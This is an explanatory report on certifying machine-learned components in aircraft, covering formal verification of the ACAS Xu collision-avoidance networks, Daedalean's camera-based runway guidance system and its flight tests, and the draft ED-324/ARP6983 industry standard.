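A small error in a score can change which advisory has the best score. Trained with the usual measure of error, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. The team then penalised errors more heavily if they pushed the best advisory's score towards the others, which raised agreement to 90–94%. The single network was also fifty times slower than a table lookup, so the team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each takes the other five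 quantities as inputs and outputs five scores.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the table allowed 1.47 near-collisions per 10,000. The rate for the first set of small networks was 1.85, which fell to 1.45 after two changes to the training. The final networks reversed their advice in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

These networks are an unusually easy case for learning assurance because the training data covered every point of the grid and the correct output at each point was known, which is never true of runway photographs. But a network also produces outputs between the grid points, and simulations cannot check them all.

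### What it means to prove something about a network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. For a neural network, the property usually has the form "if the inputs are in this region, the outputs satisfy this condition".

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

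- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- output y = h₁ + h₂

Let both inputs lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This range is the input box. The property to prove is that y is never more than 1.

A quick method is to bound each neuron separately. Since x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, h₁ is at most 1, and so is h₂. Their sum is therefore at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the two neurons cannot both be large at once.

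An exact method checks each combination of active neurons (which pass on their sum) and inactive neurons (which give zero). If only h₁ is active, y = x₁ − x₂, and if only h₂ is active, y = x₂ − x₁. Both are at most 1. If neither is active, y = 0. If both are active, x₁ must equal x₂, so y is also 0. These four cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the box, so the property holds. If the property were instead that y never exceeds 0.9, the first case would give a counterexample, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

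Within each case everything is linear, so a computer can use the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Two neurons give only four cases, but the 300 neurons in each ACAS Xu network give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) avoided most of those cases with *Reluplex*, an algorithm that extends the simplex method. It lets values temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs to that neuron have failed. Each split also narrows the range of other neurons, and splitting about a tenth of them was often enough to resolve the rest. The team also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

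They tested ten properties on the 45 prototype networks. For each property, the program searched for an input that would violate it. If an exhaustive search found none, that proved the property held.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours (for the 41) |
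| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the output is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the output is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
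| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the output is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Three further checks for consistent advice in a given region | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 6 hours |

The failure of the "weak left" property exposed a real fault: the network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already suggested this, and the team planned to retrain the network. The failure on 35 networks arose because they strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the system did not need the property they had specified.

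People must therefore still judge which properties to check, much as they had to judge which requirements to write for MCAS. Proving that a property is true can also establish little about safety. A network that output a strong left turn in every situation would pass both versions of that test, because it would never output "clear of conflict" with an intruder ahead.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes in the inputs, such as sensor errors, could change the advisory. They tested five arbitrary encounters on one network. In three, the advisory stayed the same under every change up to the largest size tested, though proving this took four hours for one of them. In the other two, some change in that range altered the advisory. Proving that advisories were stable across all encounters at once was possible only on small networks.

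Verification tools have improved since 2017. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, handles more kinds of network and can divide a problem among many processors. Other tools start with quick bounds like those in the example above and split neurons only where the bounds are too loose. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original method to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images.

Image networks remain much harder to verify, partly because they have so many inputs. With five inputs, an engineer can describe a whole region of encounters in a line or two, but a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and there is no similarly short description of "pictures of a runway". Proofs about image networks therefore tend to cover small changes to particular pictures, which provides much weaker assurance.

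Rounding is a subtler problem. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers to a limited precision, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence without guaranteeing a correct result. One remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check exactly. The aircraft's computer also rounds numbers. In the two-neuron example, the proof allows y to reach exactly 1, so a rounding error in flight could take it just above the proved limit. For ACAS Xu, tiny errors matter mainly where two advisories have almost the same score, which is also where the advice changes.

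### Following the aircraft through an encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a single network. In flight, the drone turns, the geometry changes, and a second later another network may give different advice. To show that the drone avoids a collision, engineers must analyse the networks and the motion of both aircraft together, which they call closed-loop verification.

One forward approach, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), defines the set of all states that an ACAS Xu controller and its aircraft could reach within a given time, to try to prove that none is unsafe. These sets grow quickly, so researchers had applied forward methods only to small groups of starting positions or to simplified systems. Analysing one smaller system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 hours of processor time.

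Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions instead. They rounded the networks' inputs, so that positions, speeds and headings could take only a limited number of values. They then divided all near-collisions, with the aircraft less than 150 metres apart horizontally and at the same height, into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advisory needed to reach that group. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier positions remained, no encounter could end in that group. If a path led back to 18.5 kilometres, where the system switches on, they had found a way for the system to fail.

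The search assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. Even so, it usually found a collision in less than a minute. The collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding.

Many of the cases involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. In some, the drone began to turn as soon as the system switched on but was too slow to get clear, which switching on at a longer range might fix. In a more worrying case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the networks commanded a turn back into it. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe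 the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale.

Simulation would have found some of these collisions. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. Each batch contained about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, but only about one batch in 14 contained a collision when they were closing vertically. Even 150 million simulations of each kind missed the most extreme combinations of speed that the backward search found. These figures do not give the risk in real traffic, because the sampling gave rare speeds the same weight as common ones. The collisions also do not show whether the original table would have done better.

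Bak and Tran did prove safety for a drone flying at about 1,100 to 1,320 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 1,058 kilometres per hour, slightly below that range, they found another collision. The proof also covers the distance between the aircraft only at one-second intervals, and applies only to the networks with the rounding step in place.

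A manufacturer could deal with the last restriction by installing the rounding step in the aircraft. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table again, with a finite number of possible inputs, but would take up far less memory than the original table. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for certification, usually with a small loss of performance. The method works for a network of any size or type because it runs the network without analysing its neurons. However, it requires the network to have few inputs, so it suits ACAS Xu but not a network that processes camera images.

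## A camera-based landing system and the origin of learning assurance

Daedalean, a Zurich company, built a system that guides a light aircraft towards a runway using camera images. One of its neural networks takes 49,152 numbers as input, far too many for the methods that worked on ACAS Xu, so Daedalean and two regulators looked for statistical evidence instead. Their work produced learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a machine-learned component, from collecting its data to installing it in an aircraft.

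EASA published the report of a first joint project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in March 2020, and a second project ran until May 2021. The FAA then sponsored a year-long study of the landing system itself. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), who were Daedalean staff and not independent assessors, describe that study in detail in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*.

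### From picture to glide path

The camera takes six pictures a second. A first neural network, the detector, searches each picture for runways and draws a box around any it finds. Ordinary software tracks the boxes from one picture to the next. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out the area around it and shrinks the cutout to 128 by 128 pixels.

A second network, the extractor, measures the shape of the runway in this small picture. It outputs six numbers: two coordinates for the point where the runway's sidelines would meet if extended, three angles, and the distance in pixels from that point to the near end of the runway. The software then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from these numbers. A narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one far away in a single picture, so the software also needs the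 runway's true width, which it takes from a database. Finally, a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining noisy measurements with a prediction of motion, smooths the result.

The pilot sees an outline of the runway drawn over the camera picture, and a display of how far the aircraft is from the chosen glide path, sideways and vertically. In an autonomous aircraft, the autopilot would receive the same information as numbers, with an estimate of their uncertainty. The pilot can use the outline to check the calculated position. If the outline lies on the real runway and the database is correct, the position is right, regardless of what happened inside the network.

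The extractor consists of four networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting values. Each network estimates the six measurements and the size of its own error. If the estimated errors are large or the networks disagree, the picture is probably unlike the training data, and the system should reject it. Engineers call this check out-of-distribution detection. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on a mix of genuine runway pictures and false detections collected in flight. At their chosen threshold, it accepted 96.4% of the genuine pictures, and 1.4% of the pictures it accepted showed no runway.

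The operational design domain is limited to daytime, visibility of at least 4 kilometres, and hard runways with visible markings. Guidance begins about 3.7 kilometres from the runway and ends 560 metres before it, so the pilot still has to land the aircraft.

Balduzzi and colleagues rated wrong guidance without a warning as major if the system only advises a pilot, and as catastrophic if an autopilot follows it. They therefore assigned the guidance function Level C in the first case and Level A in the second. The lower rating assumes that the pilot will look out of the window, notice the error and correct it. This is reasonable in daylight, but Boeing's rating of MCAS also depended on what pilots would notice, and Balduzzi and colleagues present no tests of the assumption with their hazard tables.

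### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from aircraft requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. The first CoDANN project added a second dip, which made a W. The first dip covers data and training, the middle peak covers verifying the trained model, and the second dip covers moving the model to the aircraft's computer. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) set out the steps, and Balduzzi and colleagues applied them to the landing system.

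The process begins with requirements. Some concern the program that runs the network, such as a limit of 5 milliseconds for each calculation, and developers handle these under DO-178C. Others describe the pictures the network must cope with, including brightness, contrast and distance to the runway. This second group expresses the operational design domain in a form that engineers can check against data, and it is hard to write. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that EASA specifies properties such a domain must have but gives developers no format or method for defining one.

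Data management produces labelled pictures that reflect the requirements. Daedalean collected pictures at 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and trained staff marked the runway in more than 200,000 of them, taking about 20 seconds for each. The company added 30,000 computer-generated pictures. Rotating, cropping and brightening the originals expanded the training set to about 100 million examples. A second team inspected a random sample from each batch and could accept or reject the batch but not correct it, which kept marking and inspection separate.

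Data coverage is the counterpart of structural coverage here. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, making 1,000 boxes, and found pictures in about 700. Many of the empty boxes were positions that are dangerous to fly in, such as steep approaches far off to one side. But the 70% figure depends heavily on the grid. Coverage would be 100% with one interval per parameter, while ten intervals for each of six parameters would make a million boxes, five times the number of real pictures.

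Before training, the engineers choose the measures of success and the candidate designs. They train a model on one set of pictures, check it on a second, called the validation set, and adjust. In an example using the detector, the first model memorised its training pictures and got steadily worse on the validation set. A simpler model, trained on more varied pictures, learned too little. Two more rounds of adjustment reduced the errors on both sets.

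Verifying a trained model requires a third set of pictures, the test set, which nobody has used to make choices about the model. Daedalean did not collect one, because of the cost and because the design was unfinished, so Balduzzi and colleagues used the validation pictures instead. Some of these showed runways that the network had never seen in training. Partway through training, the median error in the height of the point where the sidelines meet was 1.6 pixels on familiar runways and 16.8 on unfamiliar ones. The network also badly underestimated its errors on unfamiliar runways. The true value should fall within one estimated standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time, but it did so only 23% of the time on those runways, compared with 73% on familiar ones. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the final model, too, had memorised some aspects of the training runways.

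They also blurred small patches of each picture to see which parts affected the network's answer. The runway's corners and edges and the horizon mattered most, while most of the surroundings mattered little. This is reassuring about what the network uses, but it does not measure how well it would perform at a new airport.

The next step converts the model to run on flight hardware, which can involve rounding its numbers or removing parts of it. Daedalean did little of this for the study. The test aircraft carried a commercial computer with a graphics processor, and the company had not developed the flight software to meet DO-178C. Engineers then verify the installed model by running it on the same pictures as before and checking its speed and memory use. If the installed model does well on enough suitable pictures, the case for trusting it depends less on the training software, which is usually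 commercial and open-source code not written to aviation standards.

The last step is an independent check of the data. Reviewers confirm that the pictures match the requirements and that no test picture was used in training. Daedalean's storage system gives every file a code calculated from its contents and records the codes of the files it came from, so a reviewer can trace a model back to particular flights. The project did not have a finished test set, however, so it could not carry out the most important part of this check.

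### How much a million pictures would prove

EASA has called a generalisation guarantee a crucial characteristic of learning assurance. Such a guarantee limits how much worse a model can do on new pictures than on those its developers have measured. In its general form, it is

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

E_in is the average error on the collected pictures. E_out is the average error over all the pictures the system could encounter in its operational design domain, each weighted by how often it occurs. The tolerance ε is the largest gap between these two averages that the guarantee allows, and δ is the chance that the collected pictures were so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

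One way to find ε starts from the complexity of the model and the amount of training data. For large networks, this usually gives a limit too weak to use. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a result for a well-known set of photographs in which theory guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5%, while the measured accuracy was 65%. They therefore relied on measured errors, assumed to follow a normal curve, which gives

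ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

Here n is the number of independent test pictures and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, converts a probability into a distance along the normal curve. Errors are in units of the network's estimated standard deviation, so an error of 1 is the typical size the network predicts.

In their example, Balduzzi and colleagues assumed a million test pictures. They set σ to a deliberately high 5 and δ to about 8 × 10⁻⁹, which makes erf⁻¹(1 − δ) about 4.07. The tolerance is then 1.414 × 5 × 4.07 / 1,000, or 0.029. The average error in the horizontal position of the point where the sidelines meet was 0.284, so the true average should lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

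That bound is tight, but it requires a million pictures, and the six validation sets held only about 12,000 in total. For 12,000 pictures, the same formula gives a tolerance of 0.26 and a range from 0.02 to 0.55. Collecting a million would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and marking them would take 20 people about six weeks.

The pictures would not be independent either. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors persist for about three seconds, or 18 pictures. A million consecutive pictures are therefore equivalent to about 55,000 independent ones, which widens the tolerance from 0.029 to 0.12. Even 55,000 is too high, because thousands of pictures of one runway reveal little about the next. The team also left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data, so the guarantee cannot cover runways like it.

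A more basic limitation is that the bound applies to averages, while accidents come from rare large errors. The worst values that the calculation allows for the same quantity are an average of 0.313 and a standard deviation of 0.739. With these values, if the errors follow a normal curve exactly, about one picture in 7,000 has an error more than three times the size the network expects, or one picture in every 13 approaches of 90 seconds. But Balduzzi and colleagues found that the real errors departed from the normal curve mostly at the extremes, where this estimate depends on it. The very small δ does not help, because it is the chance of having drawn a misleading set of pictures, not a rate of failures per flight hour.

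The software around the networks can tolerate many isolated errors. If the detector misses the runway in one picture out of ten, and the software stops tracking after five misses in a row, the chance of losing the runway during five minutes of tracking is about 1.6%. If it stops only after ten misses in a row, the chance drops to 1.6 in ten million. Both figures assume that misses are independent, but two seconds of glare could cause twelve in a row. The Kalman filter removed the large swings in simulated approaches, but the simulation also treated errors as independent, drawing a new random error for every picture. An error that lasts several seconds is much harder to smooth out.

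### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing made two flights from Melbourne, Florida, while FAA staff observed. It flew 18 approaches at two other airports and landed back at Melbourne after each flight. The table follows the main account by Balduzzi and colleagues, with one detail from their appendix.

| Flight | Runway | Approaches in training data | Test approaches | Result |
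|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all, with brief losses of the runway during abrupt manoeuvres |
| 1 | Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| 1 | Melbourne 9L | 4 | Final landing | Good guidance on a steep, 8-degree approach |
| 2 | Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Guidance on all, with a brief loss of the runway during an abrupt manoeuvre |
| 2 | Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began 2.6 kilometres out, and later as the light faded |
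| 2 | Melbourne 9L | 4 | Final landing | No guidance in low light |

On the first approach, guidance began 3.5 kilometres from the runway and mostly stayed within a corridor of 0.3 degrees around the GPS track. That angle corresponds to a height of about 24 metres at that distance and 8 metres where guidance ends. The GPS readings were accurate only to about 10 metres, so the comparison cannot reveal small errors. Balduzzi and colleagues plotted the individual approaches but gave no overall error statistics for the flights.

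The two failures at Vero Beach 12L occurred when a parallel runway came into view first. The system calculated that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance, which is the safe response. At Vero Beach 12R, it slightly underestimated height and distance because the runway's width in the database was wrong. While cruising between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. In the evening, the FAA pilots could see a runway that the system could not detect, although the light by then was outside the system's operational design domain.

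The most serious failures appear only in the appendix. On two approaches during the second flight, the system tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. It had no working monitor to warn the pilot, so this was the failure condition the team had rated as major. Out-of-distribution detection was unfinished and switched off that day. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the later version easily catches such cases, which is plausible, but that version did not fly in these tests. They write in their summary that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. AVweb (2022) introduced Daedalean's press release with a similar description of robust performance on trained and untrained runways. The record supports the milder conclusion that the system often worked on runways that were not in its training data. Eighteen approaches on four runways are far too few to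 estimate how often it would mislead a pilot.

### What the regulators took from it

One aim of the FAA project was to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the agency's certification rules. The published report contains no FAA finding on this and carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the process with the ten groups of objectives in DO-178C. Four groups, including configuration management and quality assurance, needed no additional outputs, while the other six needed new evidence about the data or the network. The unfinished work included the test set, most of the fault trees, an analysis of errors that persist over time, and a check that the data matched real operations in proportion as well as in range.

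The process had more influence in Europe. EASA included the landing system as a worked example in its concept papers, which prepare for European rules on AI in aviation, while SAE International and EUROCAE were developing their own standard, ED-324/ARP6983. None of this amounted to an approval, and Cima and colleagues state that their report creates no expectation of future certification. Approving the landing system as a pilot's aid would have required showing that its guidance met Level C. The autonomous version would have needed Level A, the level at issue in a separate FAA study of a runway alignment network from GE.

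Daedalean had planned to bring machine-learned avionics to market with the established manufacturers Honeywell and Avidyne. In August 2025 the drone maker Destinus agreed to buy the company, and AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that Destinus would now prioritize uncrewed aircraft. Destinus (2026) announced in January 2026 that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million, and that Daedalean would continue to develop AI for civil aviation.

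Much of the new work is military. In ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026), the buyer's chief executive, Mikhail Kokorich, mentions interceptors, cruise missiles and drones. Another planned use is navigation without satellite signals (ASDNews, 2025), similar to the backup role the FAA project had considered for light aircraft. But missiles carry no passengers, so success in missiles would do little to show a civil regulator that a network is safe enough to guide an aircraft with people on board.

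## The draft industry standard for machine learning in aircraft

Daedalean and the regulators worked out learning assurance on one company's landing system. Companies with other machine-learned components still have no accepted standard like those for ordinary software, so they must agree with the authority case by case on what evidence to provide. The joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019 is writing such a standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983.

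The committee combines EUROCAE's Working Group 114 (WG-114) with SAE International's G-34. EUROCAE's public page for *WG-114* lists chairs from Airbus and Thales. The FAA, EASA and Brazil's aviation authority send liaison staff, according to an article in SAE Update (2024). The committee has also published a 25-page vocabulary, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which deliberately gives no guidance.

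### The machine learning constituent

Aircraft engineers divide a design into systems, each serving a function such as supplying electrical power, and items, the pieces of hardware or software that carry it out. The draft adds a unit called the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE define it as a bounded set of one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them, which engineers treat as "a single entity for assurance purposes".

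A constituent can either contain items or be part of one. If it contains items, such as a chip that runs a neural network and a separate program that prepares the chip's inputs, it forms a level between the system and those items. A constituent that is part of an item could be a small neural network inside a large flight management program whose other code is conventional.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker. The function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, and Collins replaced its slow conventional algorithm with a compact neural network. It is at Level D because the pilot is free to ignore the advice. Collins agreed its evidence with the FAA separately, without the draft standard, but the table shows how the work would divide under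 the draft.

| Step | What engineers would do | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | Work out what happens if the advice is wrong or missing | ARP4761 |
| System requirements | State what the function must do and how accurately | ARP4754 |
| Constituent requirements | State the weights, altitudes and weather the network must handle, and its largest acceptable error | ED-324/ARP6983 |
| Data management | Gather examples with correct answers, check them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets | ED-324/ARP6983 |
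| Model design | Choose, train and optimise the network | ED-324/ARP6983 |
| Model verification | Check the data and the trained network against their requirements | ED-324/ARP6983 |
| Preparation for the aircraft | Make sure the network will perform as well in the aircraft's design as it did in training | ED-324/ARP6983 |
| Implementation | Write the program that runs the network, and design any custom chip | DO-178C and DO-254 |
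| Integration | Test the complete system | ARP4754 |

The first handover comes once the system has requirements. Nobody can break these down into code for a network, so developers switch to the new standard and follow the first half of the W-shaped process that Daedalean also used. This half ends with a trained network whose parameters no longer change. A programmer then has an exact calculation to implement, so DO-178C applies unchanged.

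The second handover is harder because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, nobody can confirm that the installed network matches the trained one by examining the items one at a time. Suppose one program rounds the air temperature to the nearest degree and passes it to a second program, which runs the network. Both programs may meet their own requirements, yet the recommended altitude may differ from the one given in training because the network was trained on unrounded temperatures. Engineers have to compare the installed network with the trained one on the assembled system or, where the constituent is part of an item, on the assembled software.

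*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a chip design for running neural networks and the compiler that translates networks for it. The developers are already designing with the expectation that regulators will recognise ED-324/ARP6983. They treat compliance with DO-178C and DO-254 as a key consideration for the compiler, and they want to be able to verify that translation preserves a network's meaning.

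Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this intermediate layer to the earlier DO-297, which covers shared computers that run several aircraft functions at once and also sits between the system standards and the item standards. Adding a layer let the committee leave the existing documents unchanged, which probably made agreement easier.

### What issue 1 leaves out

The first issue of the standard covers only models that are trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples labelled with the correct answer, and that stay fixed in service. The highest level it covers is Level C. For ground systems such as air traffic control software, the equivalent limits are AL 3 and SWAL 2, from two scales in the ground standards. The issue does not cover information security or human factors.

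SAE International and EUROCAE say the limits protect against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limits were also what the members could agree on. *SAE Update* described issue 1 as a "minimum viable product" that followed several years of resolving conflicting views, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is still no agreement on guidance for Levels A and B. EASA had already decided not to accept machine-learned components at those levels at first.

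Freezing the model makes it much easier to test. The models in issue 1 may be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, although EUROCAE's terms of reference for the working group describe AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. According to a glossary from The Air Current, an aviation news service, a frozen model may be deterministic on suitable hardware. Supervised learning also makes testing easier, because testers can compare each output with a known answer. In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm rewards a model for good results, there may be no list of correct actions to check against.

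The amount of testing required is another reason to stop at Level C. By the rule of 3/n, demonstrating the target for major failure conditions takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred airliners could fly in a year. The target for hazardous conditions would take them a century. A developer could therefore run a Level C network on aircraft in service, without using its outputs, and measure whether it was good enough, if someone could establish afterwards which outputs were wrong. At Levels A and B the developer would have to rely on the new process instead, and nobody has much experience of how well it works.

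The draft standard would cover Daedalean's landing system as an aid to a pilot, which was at Level C, but not the version that steers an autopilot, which was at Level A. It would also exclude neural networks that issue collision-avoidance instructions if they had to meet Level B, as the FAA requires of airliner equipment whose failure could cause a wrong instruction. It would exclude an engine monitor that keeps learning from the engine it monitors, and probably any large language model, since developers usually refine these models by reinforcement learning.

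However, the cap applies to development rigour, and the rigour required for a given failure depends on the aircraft. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* explains that a catastrophic failure leads to Level A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only Level C on many light ones. The standard might therefore cover a network whose failure could destroy a light aircraft, but it would not cover the same network on an airliner. Designers may also be able to stay within the cap by adding an independent conventional backup, since ARP4754 sometimes allows a lower level for an item that has one. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither EASA nor the FAA relaxes the requirements for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

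The two missing subjects are more worrying than the cap. A function often qualifies for Level C or D because a pilot is expected to notice its mistakes, and Boeing's rating of MCAS showed how badly that expectation can fail. The cap therefore steers machine learning towards functions that depend on people to catch mistakes, while the standard leaves the evidence about those people to other documents. A subgroup on human factors is working on a separate report.

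The objection about security came from inside the industry. The US Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation* lists a working group from Honeywell, Northrop Grumman and GE Aerospace. It says that machine learning brings new threats, while the standards bodies were working on protection against unintentional errors. A check designed to catch honest labelling mistakes could easily miss tampered training data, because an attacker would try to make the data look normal. The committee approved a security subgroup only in July 2025, after the first ballot on the draft.

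### The drafting record

That ballot, held by SAE International, ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The total suggests wide interest more than opposition, since a comment can concern anything from a definition to punctuation. The committee was still working through them on 1 August, when EUROCAE opened its own 45-day consultation with the text at Draft 7. EUROCAE reports that this consultation also drew extensive comments, and that members have since reached strong agreement on the technical content. EASA then cited the draft in its proposed rules on AI.

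EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gave the draft's title as "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". The working group's page now gives it as "Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning", which is more modest and fits the contents better.

The target publication date has moved repeatedly. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, with a second SAE ballot in March. EUROCAE's annual report gave the third quarter of 2026, and the target is now 31 December 2026. EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft and the group's next meeting as 7 December 2026. Its governing council also has to approve publication, so the year-end date leaves little time for further argument.

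The committee is also preparing five companion reports, two with the same target date as the standard and three due in 2027:

| Report | Target date |
|---|---|
| Human factors | 31 December 2026 |
| Information security | 31 December 2026 |
| Use cases for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Supporting information for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Reinforcement learning, with an analysis of gaps in the standard | 30 June 2027 |

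The committee had planned to release the use cases, which are worked examples of how to apply the standard, in the second quarter of 2026. On the present schedule they will appear six months after the standard, and the delay may matter most to small companies. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, but the committee has not given a date for it.

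### Objections from both sides

Manufacturers want to use machine learning in ways that issue 1 does not allow. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, hope that it will detect unexpected obstacles and automatically recalculate a safe path around them. A display that warned the pilot of an obstacle might be allowed under the cap, but a system that flew a helicopter around the obstacle in poor visibility probably would not, because a wrong path could be catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues still accept the cap as the current consensus and spend more of the paper on cost.

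Bezzecchi and colleagues mainly fear having to certify everything twice. EASA wrote general guidance first and expects applicants to follow it. The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications and settle each new problem in an issue paper, a document that records an agreement with one applicant, as it did for the Collins cruise-level function. If the two authorities keep asking for different evidence, Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the extra cost to rule out machine learning in many products. They work for companies that would bear that cost, so they have an interest in saying so, but duplicated work does cost money and does little for safety.

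Builders of small aircraft and drones have a different complaint, which began with ordinary software. Another EUROCAE group, WG-127, argues that Level C is often out of proportion to the risk in light aircraft, and that some cases need a level between C and D, which does not exist. It also reports that start-ups find DO-178C abstract and hard to turn into engineering work. ED-324/ARP6983 would add to the work, since a developer must meet its objectives for the network as well as those of DO-178C for the code. WG-127 is drafting a lighter software standard that is also meant to address AI.

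The FAA's doubts are about whether the standard asks for the right evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over how good the finished model is. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system:

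- **Precision:** how closely the model's outputs match the correct answers in the data used to develop it.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside it.
- **Expected error:** how large its errors are likely to be in use, as a statistical estimate.
- **Level of confidence:** how good a calculated output is, in statistical terms.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
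- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

For the cruise-level function, a sensitivity requirement might forbid the recommended altitude from jumping by thousands of feet when the aircraft's estimated weight changes by a few kilograms. Engineers could test this directly on the finished network, regardless of how well its developers had kept records.

In a NASA presentation to RTCA, Neogi (2023) made the related point that engineers need to understand the limits of current processes and metrics for new technologies. Neogi recommended starting with simple uses that do not affect safety, such as searching large research databases, then moving to functions with clear requirements, a way to check the output, and a way to intervene if it is wrong. The cruise-level function appears to meet these conditions, which makes it a good first case but a weak test of whether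 the same approach would work at Level C.

The committee replies that its process includes measurement. The draft requires developers to verify the trained model against its performance requirements, and SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. They also hold that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct or incorrect. These two positions are in tension, because a network that misjudges one picture in several thousand may meet its threshold and count as correct, but it will still give wrong answers in flight. Whether those answers are dangerous depends on the rest of the aircraft, so the safety argument still relies heavily on the system assessment, the step that failed for MCAS.

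The FAA seems right that a good process cannot replace evidence about the finished network. But measurements of the network hold only for data that resemble real operations, a limit Daedalean encountered, and a sound process is needed to show that the data do. At Levels C and D, an authority could reasonably ask for both a sound process and measurements. The draft could include the FAA's six characteristics as requirements on the constituent without much rewriting.

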